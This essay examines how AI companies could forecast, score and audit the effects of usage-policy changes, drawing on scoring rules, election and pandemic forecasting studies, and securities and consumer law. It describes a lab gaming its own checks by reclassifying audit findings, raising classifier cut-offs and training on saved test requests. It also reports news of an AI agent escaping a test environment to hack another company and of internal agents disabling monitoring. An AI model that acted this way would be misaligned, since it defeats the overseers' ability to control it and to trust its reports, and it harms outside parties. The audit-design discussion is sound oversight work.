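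SMEX, a digital rights organisation based in Beirut, argued that a small rise in prevalence could hide a larger rise in harm, because looser enforcement detects fewer violations. This argument is only partly convincing, because Meta estimates prevalence from samples of what people view, so weaker detection wouldn't automatically lower the estimate. Looser rules would lower it, since posts that Meta now permits no longer count as violations, however much harm they do. Later figures won't settle the question either, because Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* announced that AI tools would start to help measure prevalence.

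In April 2025, Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's moderation decisions, objected in *Wide-Ranging Decisions Protect Speech and Address Harms* that Meta had announced the changes "hastily" and had published nothing about any earlier assessment of their effects on human rights. The board, which Meta funds but which operates independently, also urged the company to assess "potential adverse effects", according to Reuters' *Meta's oversight board rebukes company over policy overhaul*. By then the changes were more than three months old. Meta could still study their effects, but it could no longer set up a holdout or prove what it had expected.

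### The election experiments of 2020

Before the 2020 US election, Meta agreed to a much more careful study, in which it ran experiments on Facebook and Instagram with outside academics led by Talia Stroud and Joshua Tucker. The researchers registered their hypotheses and methods in advance. One experiment replaced the ranking algorithm with a chronological feed for a random group of consenting users for about three months. Those users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content, but their political attitudes didn't change detectably.

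The academics had the final say over the papers, and Meta didn't pay them. Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison who observed the project as an independent rapporteur, thought the research was rigorous. But he called the arrangement "independence by permission" and didn't recommend it as a model. Meta's staff controlled the raw data and knew the company's systems far better than the academics did, which influenced the questions the academics could ask.

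Chhandak Bagchi, Przemyslaw Grabowicz and colleagues made a second criticism in 2024. They found that views of news from untrustworthy sources fell by about a quarter while Meta's emergency measures around the election were in place. The comparison group in the feed experiment was therefore using a version of the normal algorithm that showed less untrustworthy news than usual. People who read the results as evidence about Facebook's usual algorithm could easily be misled.

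Random assignment still gave a fair comparison between the two feeds as they were that autumn, but it couldn't show how they would have compared in an ordinary year. An AI company that ran a perfect holdout in November 2026 would have the same problem, since it would learn only how its new rule worked during an election season, with a model it might replace within months. The company should register any other changes it plans to make during the study and disclose unplanned ones with the results.

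### Forecasts that change the result

A published forecast can affect what happens. If a company says it expects to lose 2% of its subscribers over a new rule, newspapers will report it, rivals will offer discounts, and some people who hadn't noticed the rule will leave. A forecast of misuse is more likely to prevent what it predicts. A company might publish a forecast that gives a 40% chance of at least 250 deceptive conversations, and its managers might then hire more reviewers, which keeps the number at 200.

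In 1954, the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed that a public prediction can still be correct if the forecaster allows for the reaction to it. Suppose a new rule would raise attrition by 0.4 points if the lab published no forecast, and publishing one adds 0.2 points for every point forecast. A forecast of 0.4 would then be too low, because attrition would rise by 0.48. A forecast of 0.5 would be correct, because attrition would rise by 0.4 plus 0.1.

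Companies can't do this calculation in practice because they don't know the size of that reaction. For most outcomes it is probably tiny, because few users read the policy, let alone a table of forecasts about it. It should barely affect refusals on saved requests, because those requests are fixed, although the staff who adjust the safeguards can still react. The main concerns are attrition and deliberate misuse.

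A holdout helps a little because publicity about the forecast reaches both groups, so it may change attrition in both without much changing the difference between them. Sealing the forecast would prevent a public reaction to it.

If managers hire more reviewers because of a forecast and misuse stays low, the forecast has helped, even though it looks too pessimistic. The lab should record the extra reviewers and the date they started, and leave the original probability unchanged. Otherwise staff will learn that a useful warning damages their record, and will make the next one milder.

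## Scoring the forecast

The lab's 90% range for benign refusals was 2.0% to 3.0%, and the result was 3.4%. If readers count only hits and misses, the lab can protect its record next time by forecasting 0% to 20%. It can also make its 90% ranges right exactly 90% of the time without telling readers anything useful, by forecasting 0% to 100% nine times and 71.3% to 71.4% the tenth time.

The lab in that example is perfectly calibrated but not sharp. A sharp forecast gives a narrow range or, for a yes-or-no question, a probability close to 0% or 100%. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, explain that sharpness depends only on the forecasts, while calibration depends on both the forecasts and the results. A good forecaster is as sharp as possible while staying calibrated. A proper scoring rule rewards both in a single number, and forecasters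 get the best expected score by stating what they believe.

### Yes-or-no questions

The lab also gave a 15% probability that an audit would find at least 250 deceptive conversations. The usual score for this kind of forecast is the Brier score, (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. The lab scores 0.0225 if the audit finds fewer than 250 and 0.7225 if it finds more. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens, which *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on an AI forecasting system, gives as a baseline. (Some tournaments double the score, so a company has to specify which version it uses.)

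If the staff privately believe that the probability is b, their expected score is:

> b(1 − p)² + (1 − b)p²
>
> = b(1 − b) + (p − b)²

The first term in the second line is the same whatever probability p the staff publish, and the second term is zero only if p equals b, the probability they believe. If they believe the probability is 40% but publish 15%, their expected score rises from 0.24 to about 0.30, which is worse because lower scores are better.

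The main alternative to the Brier score is the log score, the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. It penalizes extreme mistakes much more harshly, and a forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens gets an infinitely bad score. In *Who has the best probabilities?*, the mathematician Niall MacKay (2025) recalls that when he switched his department's football prediction tournament to log scores, some players who gambled near the end finished on minus infinity. A company that calls something impossible arguably deserves such a score if it happens, but its average would never recover, so the Brier score is more practical for a public record.

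### Ranges

For a 90% range, the interval score is the width of the range plus 20 times the distance by which the result falls outside it. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, explain how to use it for forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths. Again, lower is better. (Gneiting and Raftery put a minus sign in front and treat higher as better, but according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), most recent work does the opposite.)

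The table shows scores for four forecasts of the lab's benign refusal rate. One is the invented outside panel's range, and we assume the panel also gave it a 90% probability.

| Forecast | Range | Width | Penalty for missing 3.4% | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The lab | 2.0% to 3.0% | 1.0 | 20 × 0.4 = 8.0 | 9.0 |
| "No change" | 3.6% to 4.4% | 0.8 | 20 × 0.2 = 4.0 | 4.8 |
| A cautious forecaster | 1.0% to 4.0% | 3.0 | None | 3.0 |
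| The outside panel | 2.2% to 4.5% | 2.3 | None | 2.3 |

With a multiplier of 20, a lab gets its lowest expected score by reporting its honest 90% range. Raising the top of the range by 0.1 points adds 0.1 to the score for certain, but saves 2.0 points if the result is above the new top. The two balance when the chance of a result above the range is one in twenty. The same is true at the bottom, so the best range leaves out 5% on each side. For an 80% range, which leaves out 10% on each side, the multiplier is 10.

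The cautious forecaster beat the lab this time, but wide ranges score badly over many rounds if the narrower ones are right. Suppose the lab's view was correct, and the result follows a bell curve with 90% of its probability between 2.0% and 3.0%. The lab's range would then score about 1.25 on average, while the cautious range would score 3.0 nearly every time. An overconfident range of 2.4% to 2.6% would do even worse, averaging about 3.3, because its frequent misses would add much more to the score than its narrow width took off.

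Reporting the hit rate and average width separately is a poor substitute for the interval score. Gneiting and Raftery simulated 100,000 forecasts with each of several methods for making 95% ranges. One method had almost exactly the right hit rate and the smallest average width, 3.79. Ranges based on the true probabilities were slightly wider, at 4.00, but had the better interval score, 9.55 against 10.64. The first method's ranges shrank when the result was hardest to predict. A company could produce the same pattern by giving narrow ranges for its most uncertain rules and wide ranges for the routine ones.

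One surprising result can dominate the average score. For example, someone might have forecast, with 80% probability, that 2% to 5% of Anthropic's ban appeals would succeed in each half-year from late 2024 to early 2026. They would have scored 3 in each of the first three periods and 59 in the last, when 10.6% succeeded. The average of 17 is far from all four scores, so the results table should show each score as well as the average.

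### The forecast to beat

The lab's 9.0 is hard to interpret without a comparison. The score is in percentage points, whereas a forecast of the number of banned accounts could easily score in the millions. A good Brier score can also mean that the questions were easy. If a company asks about events that happen 2% of the time, it can score about 0.02 by answering 2% to everything.

A benchmark forecast solves much of this problem. In the campaign example, the "no change" benchmark is January's refusal rate of 4.0%, plus or minus 0.4 points. It requires no knowledge of the new rule, yet it scored 4.8, while the forecast by the staff who wrote the rule scored 9.0 (lower is better). Both forecasts were wrong, but the benchmark was closer. For a forecast of the rule's effect, the equivalent benchmark would be a narrow range around zero.

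Benchmarks that predict no change are harder to beat than they sound. During the COVID-19 pandemic, American research teams submitted weekly forecasts to a shared hub, whose baseline used the latest week's case count as its central estimate for each of the next four weeks. Lopez, Cramer and colleagues (2024) found in *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* that only 7 of 22 teams beat this baseline at the state level. Forecasters did better on deaths, which tend to follow cases after a delay. In *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*, 18 models beat the baseline, and a combination of the models had 39% less error than the baseline.

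Subtracting the benchmark's score from the company's is safer than dividing by it, because nothing the company forecasts can change the benchmark's score. Dividing would make the company's forecast look almost twice as bad as "no change". Gneiting and Raftery warn that scores of this kind generally give forecasters a reason to misstate their true beliefs, although for yes-or-no questions the advantage of doing so shrinks as the forecasts accumulate. To combine outcomes with different units, the company can divide each difference by a scale it fixed in advance, such as the width of the benchmark range.

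The scores also shouldn't decide who wins a prize. A forecaster in second place near the end of a tournament has a reason to exaggerate, because only a lucky gamble can win. MacKay was tempted to do the opposite when he was leading his department's first tournament. He made his last few forecasts more cautious than his calculations, then realised that they almost matched the bookmakers' odds, which his closest rival had been copying all along. A bonus for beating the benchmark would tempt a policy team in the same way. If the company pays for accuracy at all, the payment should be proportional to the score.

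### Fixing the grading rules first

The lab could also choose a weak benchmark after seeing the result. A "no change" range of 3.9% to 4.1% would have scored 10.2, making the lab's score of 9.0 look like a success. The lab therefore has to register the benchmark, including the width of its range, with the forecast.

The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, shows how much the grading rules can matter. Each edition ends with about ten predictions for the next twelve months, and the report grades them publicly a year later. Of 69 predictions made from 2018 to 2025, it counted 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. The success rate is 48% if only full hits count, 57% if partial hits count as half, and 67% if they count in full.

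The choice matters even more for the 2025 predictions, which had 2 hits, 5 partial hits and 3 misses. The score is 20%, 45% or 70%, depending on whether a partial hit counts as zero, half or one. The forecasters publish two overall figures and a reason for each grade, never edit the original wording of a prediction, and tell readers to treat the partial hits "with appropriate suspicion". This is about as good as self-grading gets, but readers still have to choose between the two figures.

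By their definition, a partial hit is a prediction that gets the direction right but fails a specific condition, such as the event's size. The lab's refusal forecast would probably qualify, since refusals did fall. The lab would then earn half credit for a forecast that did worse than assuming no change. The interval score penalizes a near miss less than a distant one, so nobody has to decide what counts as partly right.

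A success rate also doesn't measure how difficult the predictions were. State of AI notes that it could score well by predicting that nothing unusual will happen. It prefers riskier predictions, such as whether a particular acquisition will collapse, so its 48% success rate may reflect more skill than another forecaster's 80%.

All this can be settled beforehand. *A pre-registered short-term forecasting study of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* (Bracher, Wolffram and colleagues, 2021) compared forecasts from thirteen teams over ten weeks. The organisers registered their evaluation plan on 8 October 2020, four days before the first forecasts. Most models were overconfident, and the study's combined forecasts did well but did not clearly beat the best individual models. After such a result, the organisers might have been tempted to look for a more flattering score. The lab's template should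 have a similar entry that names the score, the benchmark and the treatment of missing results.

### How little ten forecasts prove

A company that makes three forecasts for each policy change will have about ten results after three or four changes. If its 90% ranges are perfectly calibrated and the outcomes are independent, it will still get seven or fewer right about 7% of the time. A badly overconfident company, whose ranges contain the result only 70% of the time, will get eight or more right about 38% of the time. A record of eight out of ten therefore wouldn't show whether a company was well calibrated or badly overconfident.

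With fifty independent ranges, it is much easier to tell a calibrated company from an overconfident one. If the pass mark is 41, the calibrated company fails about 2% of the time and the overconfident one passes about 4% of the time.

Small differences in skill take far longer to detect. If the true probabilities are around 50%, a forecaster who is always 10 points off has an expected Brier score only 0.01 worse than a perfect forecaster's. MacKay calculates that the worse forecaster will get the better score about 16% of the time over 100 questions, and about 2% of the time over 400. *Foresight Arena* (2026), which describes a public contest for AI forecasters, estimates that reliably detecting the small edge a good model might have over market prices would take 2,200 to 15,500 predictions.

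Picking the best of many forecasters is even less reliable. *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (Aldous, 2019) simulates a tournament with 300 forecasters and 100 questions. When the field included some almost perfect forecasters, they never won, and the winner was most likely to be around the 100th most accurate. The best forecasters gave nearly the same answers and so had nearly the same scores, while a few of the many weaker ones scored higher because their errors happened to lean toward the actual outcomes. The simulation assumes that forecasters' errors are independent, which is unrealistic because they read the same news. Even so, a company that rehires whichever outsider had the best score last year may well be choosing someone who was lucky rather than the most accurate forecaster.

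#### Outcomes that move together

The calculation for ten forecasts assumed that the results were independent. But a new model may change refusals of election, medical and cybersecurity requests at the same time. If ten ranges always succeed or fail together, they are no more informative than one. The overconfident company would then get ten out of ten 70% of the time, and the calibrated one would get zero out of ten 10% of the time.

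Real cases fall between full independence and perfect correlation. To estimate the equivalent number of independent forecasts, a standard formula divides the number of forecasts, n, by 1 + (n − 1)r, where r is the average correlation between the hits. With a correlation of 0.3, ten forecasts count as about 2.7 independent ones.

The COVID-19 case forecasts failed in many states at once, when people most needed them. In November 2020, as the winter wave began, the 95% ranges in the hub's combined forecast contained the next week's cases in fewer than half of the states and territories. Something similar happened in later surges, and in December 2021 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention stopped posting the case forecasts. Someone who had checked all fifty states in a quiet month might have mistaken the results for fifty independent pieces of evidence that the ranges were reliable.

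Bracher and colleagues note in their guide to interval scores that the usual statistical test has no widely accepted version for forecasts that depend on each other in this way. A cautious approach is to treat each group of related forecasts as one observation. *What a Forecasting Leaderboard Can Establish* (2026) does this for rankings of AI models that forecast series of data, grouping all the tests from one data source. On one of the leaderboards, it couldn't reliably separate any of the nine neighbouring pairs in the top ten. For usage policies, the natural group is the policy change, so thirty forecasts about one rewrite count as a single observation and are very little test of a company's calibration, even though the company learns a lot about that rewrite.

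#### Pooling years and companies

At the rate of Anthropic's five versions since September 2023, a company making three forecasts for each new policy would need about a decade to collect fifty, even if every outcome were independent. Five companies forecasting at the same rate could together collect fifty in about two years.

The pooled record would show whether AI companies in general are overconfident about their rules. If they are, each company could widen its ranges. The record would also give forecasters base rates they now lack, such as how much refusals of benign requests usually change after a company loosens a rule. It would reveal less about any one company, because the pooled score can look good even when one company in five forecasts carelessly.

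Comparing the companies with each other is harder. A company with a stable product has easier outcomes to forecast than one that releases a new model every month, and MacKay concludes that there is no fair way to compare scores on different sets of events. Measuring each score against a benchmark helps but doesn't remove the problem. The companies could improve the comparison by each forecasting its own refusal rate on the same set of prompts. Even then, an election or a widely copied jailbreak would affect all of them at once, so five companies in one year provide less evidence than one company would over five years if its product and staff stayed the same.

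### Rare, severe incidents

More data won't help much with the incidents that matter most. Suppose a company puts the yearly chance of a catastrophic misuse of its model at 1%, and outside forecasters put it at 5%. If nothing happens that year, the company's Brier score is 0.0001 and the outsiders' is 0.0025. Both scores look excellent, and the difference is negligible. After ten years without a catastrophe, the company will have the better score, but that outcome was only about 1.5 times as likely under its estimate as under the outsiders' (90% against 60%). If a catastrophe does happen, both scores will be terrible, and one event still won't settle which estimate was better.

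A different scoring rule can improve the incentives. MacKay describes one for earthquake forecasters, who lose a share of their normal payment equal to the probability they state, and a further penalty if an earthquake happens after they gave it a low probability. Raising a forecast from one in a million to one in ten costs almost a tenth of the payment in a year without an earthquake. If an earthquake happens, the higher forecast reduces the penalty from about 14 times the normal payment to about 2.3 times. The rule is proper, meaning that forecasters still maximize their expected payment by stating the probability they believe, but it can't add to the limited information from a few years without earthquakes.

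Forecasts of a catastrophe may take a long time to score, but a company can score forecasts of less severe events, such as the number of violations at the second-highest severity level or how many paid testers get past a safeguard. However, a good record of forecasting fake reviews is weak evidence that the company understands biological weapons. The company should still publish its estimate for the catastrophe and explain its reasons, so that readers can challenge them long before the forecast can be scored.

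### Options the company rejected

As with OpenAI's forecast about delaying GPT-4, nobody can normally score a forecast for an option the company rejects. This can distort the forecasts. In *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, Chen, Kash and colleagues give the example of a manager who will hire whichever of two developers a prediction market considers more likely to finish a project on time. The market gives developer A a 60% chance and developer B an 80% chance. An expert believes A's chance is really 70% and agrees about B. The expert earns money only by improving the forecast for the developer who is hired, so an honest report earns nothing, because the manager will hire B. If the expert instead raises A's figure to 70% and pretends that B is incompetent, pushing B's figure below 70%, the manager hires A and the expert earns money for improving A's forecast.

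The computer scientists Othman and Sandholm showed that no scoring rule can remove the incentive to forecast dishonestly if the decision maker always picks the option with the best forecast. For example, staff who prefer one draft of a rule could predict that misuse would double under the alternative. If the company then adopted their draft, it would never find out that they were wrong.

Chen and colleagues prove that forecasters have an incentive to be honest only if every option has some chance of being chosen at random. The lower the chosen option's chance, the more its score has to be scaled up. An option with a 5% chance, for example, would have its score multiplied by 20. But the company would have to adopt that option one time in twenty, even if everyone expected it to be worse. That might be acceptable when choosing between two wordings of a warning message, but hardly when setting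 a rule on child safety.

Forecasts of refusals are easier to resolve, even for a rejected rule, because the lab can run its 10,000 saved requests through the draft safeguards. This doesn't work for misuse or attrition, because users never encounter the rejected rule.

Asking forecasters how much misuse they expect if a company tightens a rule, and how much if it doesn't, can also mislead. A company is more likely to tighten a rule when misuse is already rising, so forecasters may expect more misuse if the rule is tightened, even if they think tightening it would reduce misuse. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) discusses the same problem with mask mandates during the pandemic, and recommends asking forecasters to assume that the policy takes effect immediately and everything else stays the same.

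Karger and colleagues also propose a way to reward forecasts that nobody can check. Two separate panels of good forecasters answer the same question, and each member's score depends on how close their forecast is to the other panel's median. If members expect the other panel to work hard and be honest, their best strategy is to look for the truth themselves.

The researchers asked 1,284 online participants to forecast things they could check within a month, such as the weather and oil prices. They told one randomly chosen group that its prizes depended on accuracy, and another that its prizes depended on matching a panel of superforecasters. The two groups' central estimates were about equally accurate, and both were more accurate than those of a third group whose prizes were random. The matching group did slightly worse than the accuracy group when the researchers scored full ranges. In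 a second study, two teams of a dozen strong forecasters used the matching method to rank COVID-19 policies by how many deaths each would prevent.

A company could use this method to compare a new rule with the alternatives before choosing one. But the panels can share a mistake, as a Delphi group can, and the method gives panelists a reason to leave out anything the other panel doesn't know. An employee who knew about the April model would match the outsiders better by ignoring it, unless the file that both panels read mentioned it.

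## Checking the numbers, and the legal and security costs of publishing them

A good forecasting score means little if the company can change the result. In the campaign example, the lab gave only a 15% probability that an audit by its own reviewers would find 250 or more conversations that break its rules on deceiving voters. If the reviewers have found 262 by the last day, the lab could improve its score by reclassifying 13 of them as ordinary political exaggeration, which would bring the count down to 249.

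### Meeting the forecast without being right

An outside auditor who rereads a random 1,000 of the lab's 50,000 conversations would probably see none of those 13. It's better for the auditor to reread every conversation that a reviewer or classifier marked as suspicious at any stage, perhaps 600 of them, and to do so without seeing the lab's verdicts. The lab therefore has to keep each conversation's earlier labels as well as its final one.

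The auditor can also slip 200 conversations from the January audit into the reviewers' queue. If the reviewers called 100 of these deceptive in January and only 80 in May, they have become more lenient, intentionally or not. Freezing the definitions doesn't prevent this by itself, because reviewers can read the same definition differently when they know which answer their employer wants.

Forecasts of detected misuse are easier to manipulate. A classifier typically gives each conversation a score between 0 and 1, and the company flags everything above a cut-off. Suppose a company has forecast 3,000 to 3,600 violations in a quarter. With two weeks left, it has found 3,300 and is on track for 3,900, so it raises the cut-off from 0.70 to 0.85. It then flags 120 violations in those two weeks instead of 600, and the total of 3,420 falls within the forecast range.

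An auditor could catch this by taking 10,000 conversations that the company saved before the change and running them through the classifier at both settings. If the old cut-off catches 60 violations and the new one catches 12, the new setting finds a fifth as many, which accounts for the whole drop. The company may have had a good reason to raise the cut-off, such as too many false alarms, so the auditor should correct the total rather than assume bad faith.

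The lab could manipulate its refusal rate because the test date is public. It could loosen its safeguards on 28 May, rerun its 10,000 saved requests on 30 May, report 2.9% instead of 3.4%, and tighten the safeguards again in June. To prevent this, the auditor should choose several test dates without telling the lab, including one after the deadline. More subtly, the lab could train the model on the saved requests so that it answers those but still refuses similar ones. To detect this, the auditor should use a second set of 10,000 requests, drawn in the same way, that it keeps private. If the app declines 2.9% of the lab's set and 3.5% of the auditor's, the gap is slightly more than chance would usually produce.

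The same approach works for ban appeals. Anthropic's reviewers rejected about 356,000 appeals in the first half of 2026. Suppose an auditor reviews a random sample of 400 and decides that 20 should have succeeded. That would imply roughly 17,800 more mistaken bans and raise the estimated share of appeals that should have succeeded from 10.6% to about 15%. With a sample of 400, the true share could be from 13% to 17%.

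A late change can still improve the product. For example, a lab might see a high refusal rate and permanently fix its classifier, even if it does so to make its forecast come true. Another reason to test again after the deadline is to check that such a fix is still in place.

### Who could check today

These checks require someone outside the company who can see conversations, labels and settings. Several existing arrangements come part of the way.

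| Arrangement | When it happens | What the outsiders judge | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procedural review of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | Every year | Whether Anthropic kept its main procedural commitments | It concerns catastrophic risks, and a company can follow every procedure and still miscount |
| External review of Anthropic's Risk Reports | Under narrow conditions, or at the request of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | The report, including whether redactions change its conclusions | The reports don't cover refusals, everyday misuse or attrition |
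| Audit under the EU's Digital Services Act | Every year | Compliance with the Act, with access to all relevant data and premises | It applies only to services that the Commission has designated |
| The accounting firm EY's audit of Meta's moderation figures | For the last quarter of 2021 | Whether Meta calculated the figures correctly | EY tested the figures against Meta's own definitions |

Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the conditions for outside review were narrow in February 2026. A model had to be "highly capable", meaning roughly that it could automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams, and Anthropic had to judge its own redactions to the report significant. Otherwise, they write, Anthropic would be "grading its own homework". In April, Anthropic gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the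 company, the power to request an outside review and approve the reviewers.

Anthropic argued that broader outside review wasn't feasible because no well-established organisations existed to do it. Williams and Freund replied that the company could help create them by committing to work with them. Anthropic's argument is even weaker for usage policies. Judging whether a model could sabotage its successors takes rare expertise, but recounting appeals and checking a log of classifier settings are close to ordinary audit work, as EY's work for Meta suggests.

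Privacy is a better objection, since the auditor would be reading people's conversations with a chatbot. The auditor could work on the company's premises with copies from which the company has removed names, but what people tell a chatbot can still identify them. The company would also be paying its own auditor, so someone other than the policy team should choose the firm. Anthropic's trust could choose it if Anthropic extended the trust's new powers from Risk Reports to forecasts.

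### Forecasts as evidence of foreseeable harm

In a US negligence suit, the plaintiff generally has to show that the harm was foreseeable and that the company didn't take reasonable care to prevent it. A published forecast could help prove both. Suppose a company forecasts 40 serious frauds next year, with average losses of $500,000, and has turned down a $2 million safeguard that would prevent half of them. The safeguard would be expected to prevent $10 million in losses. Under a formula from the judge Learned Hand, it is negligent to leave out a precaution that costs less than the harm it would be expected to prevent. Without the forecast, the plaintiff's lawyers would normally have to hire an expert to estimate those numbers.

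Plaintiffs already use OpenAI's publications in this way. On 14 October 2026, eight states sued the company in their own courts. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the main charge is that OpenAI made unfounded claims about the safety of harmful products. The states also cite OpenAI's admissions about an incident in July, when its AI agent escaped from a test environment and hacked into another AI company, Hugging Face.

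Florida had sued in June. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) quotes OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, in which the company warned that the model might respond to unsafe requests by "giving advice on committing crimes". Florida argues that OpenAI has known of the danger for years. The complaint also quotes OpenAI's later admission that a 2024 model, GPT-4o, "skewed toward responses that were overly supportive but disingenuous". Tech Justice Law Project's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), filed for a private plaintiff, quotes the same sentence.

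California followed on 16 November. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that the state's attorney general cited two documents OpenAI had published in the previous weeks. In one, the company disclosed that AI agents it used internally had been able to disable monitoring. In the other, it found that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. OpenAI replied that every major AI lab had identified this problem and that California was singling out OpenAI. A company lawyer would therefore have good reason to advise against voluntarily publishing more findings like these.

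But none of these statements included a numerical forecast of harm, and the states still alleged that OpenAI knew of the dangers. California calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable" because of OpenAI's poor security practices (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). A forecast would give plaintiffs a number, but they can evidently argue foreseeability without one.

Keeping the forecast private wouldn't keep it out of court either. In June, New York's attorney general served OpenAI with a subpoena on behalf of 42 states. According to ConsumerAffairs' *States are probing OpenAI's impact on children and vulnerable users*, the subpoena's subjects include user engagement and retention, and the internal policies that govern OpenAI's models. It could easily cover an internal forecast of how many users would leave after a rule change. A company can rule out a court seeing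 its forecast only by not making one, but then it has to explain why it didn't try to predict the rule's effects.

A forecast could also help the defence. The October suits are mainly about deception, and a company that has published the number of harmful conversations it expects has at least disclosed the risk. But this defence only works if the company's advertising is consistent with its forecast. Florida alleges that OpenAI assured parents ChatGPT was safe for teenagers. A forecast would have been Florida's best evidence if OpenAI had given that assurance while predicting 60 to 90 dangerous answers to teenagers per million conversations.

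#### A precedent from road safety

Legislators could protect forecasts by law, as the US Congress did for lists of dangerous roads. From 1973, a federal programme paid states to fix their most dangerous roads if the states surveyed and ranked them. States worried that crash victims would use the rankings to sue them, and in 1987 Congress barred the rankings as evidence in lawsuits over crashes at the listed places. The Supreme Court upheld the law in 2003, but victims could still use information that agencies had collected for other purposes, such as a sheriff's accident reports.

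A similar law for AI companies would keep the forecast out of private damages suits but leave incident logs, emails and test results available. Injured people would still lose what might be their clearest evidence that the company expected the harm, so the protection should end if the company misreports the result or doesn't publish it on time. Legislators may be reluctant to pass such a law, though. In August, Meta agreed to settle child safety claims by nearly every state for $18 billion (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*), and many voters would see a law that shielded AI companies as a favour.

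### Attrition forecasts and investors

For a company that earns $20 billion a year from subscriptions, a forecast that an extra 2% of subscribers will leave implies a loss of about $400 million in annual revenue. Under US securities law, information is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important, and a loss of that size might well qualify. If the forecast turned out badly wrong, investors could claim that it had misled them.

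The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 has a safe harbour for forward-looking statements, which generally protects a company's forecast in private lawsuits if the company labels it as a forecast and warns of the specific things that could make it wrong. Even without such a warning, investors have to prove that the company knew the forecast was false. "Actual results may differ" isn't specific enough, but "a rival may cut its prices in April" might be. The safe harbour doesn't protect statements about the present or past, so the 12.0% baseline in the campaign template would have to be correct.

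The Act also doesn't protect statements made in connection with an initial public offering, or companies that don't yet file regular reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). These exclusions matter for AI companies. OpenAI filed confidentially for an offering in early June 2026, according to eWeek's *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*, and Anthropic has filed an S-1. People who buy shares in an offering can sue over a materially false statement in the S-1 without proving that the company knew it was false.

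Companies going public still have some protection. Courts may find that specific warnings kept a forecast from misleading investors. In 2015 the Supreme Court held that an honest opinion isn't a false statement just because it proves wrong, although it can mislead investors if the company omits important facts about its basis. The template's rows for reasons and earlier test results would help companies disclose those facts.

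Timing is a separate problem, because the SEC can treat unusual publicity before an offering as an illegal attempt to sell shares. One of its rules lets companies that aren't yet public keep releasing the kind of factual business information they normally publish, but it doesn't cover forecasts. Publishing a first attrition forecast a month before listing would therefore be risky.

A company can seal its attrition forecast until the results are in and publish only its forecasts of refusals and misuse, but the public then can't discuss the expected departures before the rule takes effect. It can also seal the forecast only if it expects a small loss, because SEC rules require companies to disclose known trends that are reasonably likely to have a material effect on their business. A company that expects a rule to drive away a tenth of its customers, for example, can't keep that forecast sealed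 while it sells shares.

Disclosing too little is also risky. Ten state attorneys general asked the SEC to review OpenAI, arguing that investors need complete disclosure, according to the West Virginia Attorney General's *Attorney General McCuskey, coalition of AGs urge SEC to review OpenAI*. Seven of their states have also sued the company. Lawsuits over harm also concern investors. The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI* pointed out that OpenAI would have to disclose Florida's suit as a risk in its S-1.

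The problem is much smaller once a company is listed and files regular reports, because it can publish attrition forecasts alongside its quarterly results, so all investors see them at once. But the outside forecasters will have seen the attrition data earlier, so they would have to agree in writing not to trade on it or pass it on.

### Careless forecasts and consumer law

Consumers may also rely on a forecast. Suppose a company tries 50 harmless medical questions on a new system, sees no refusals, and announces that it expects to refuse fewer than 1% of such questions. A system that refuses 5% of them would still answer all 50 about 8% of the time, so the company has very little basis for its claim. A clinic that bought a year's subscription because of the announcement could reasonably complain.

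Under Florida law, a statement is deceptive if it would probably mislead a reasonable consumer and leave that person worse off. The Florida Attorney General can seek up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, and a violation counts as wilful if the company should have known that its conduct was deceptive. The Federal Trade Commission expects companies to have a reasonable basis for factual claims before advertising them. A careful forecast is unlikely to be deceptive just because it turns out to be wrong, but a company takes a legal risk if it makes a forecast sound better supported than it is.

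The best defence is to publish the evidence with the forecast, including the number of prompts tested and the results. This doesn't reduce the company's accountability and may increase it. But lawyers may add so many qualifications that readers can't tell what the company expects, or the marketing team may turn "2.0% to 3.0% refusals, with 90% probability" into "answers 98% of your questions". The company should keep the forecast out of its advertising.

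### What a misuse forecast tells attackers

Forecasts of detected misuse can help the people a company is trying to catch. Suppose a company predicts that 85% of its child abuse reports will involve known images and 15% will involve new ones. An offender may conclude that new images are less likely to be detected. That conclusion could be wrong, since new images may just be rarer, but the forecast would still have encouraged someone to make them.

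Experienced attackers would learn less from a forecast, because someone who runs 100 fake accounts can count how many survive the week, which is better information than a company-wide forecast for the next six months. The forecast is more useful to beginners deciding whether to try, and to anyone who wants to know which rule the company enforces worst. For forecasts of refusals on a set of prompts, publishing the prompts lets attackers practise on them. The company can instead publish the refusal rate and a few example prompts, and show the rest only to the auditor.

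Anthropic faced a similar choice in October 2024, when it described its plans for stronger security. It disclosed that it would use honeypots, including fake model weights, to detect intruders, but it kept the descriptions general to avoid weakening its defences. A company can keep a misuse forecast general in the same way by grouping several rules together.

Adding up violations of different rules can hide failures. If a company forecasts 3,000 scams, 200 election violations and 20 attempts to get help with weapons, the total is 3,220. Weapons attempts could triple to 60 and raise the total by only 1.2%, well within any sensible forecast range. A company can combine rules of similar seriousness, but the most serious violations need a separate forecast, even if the company can't publish it.

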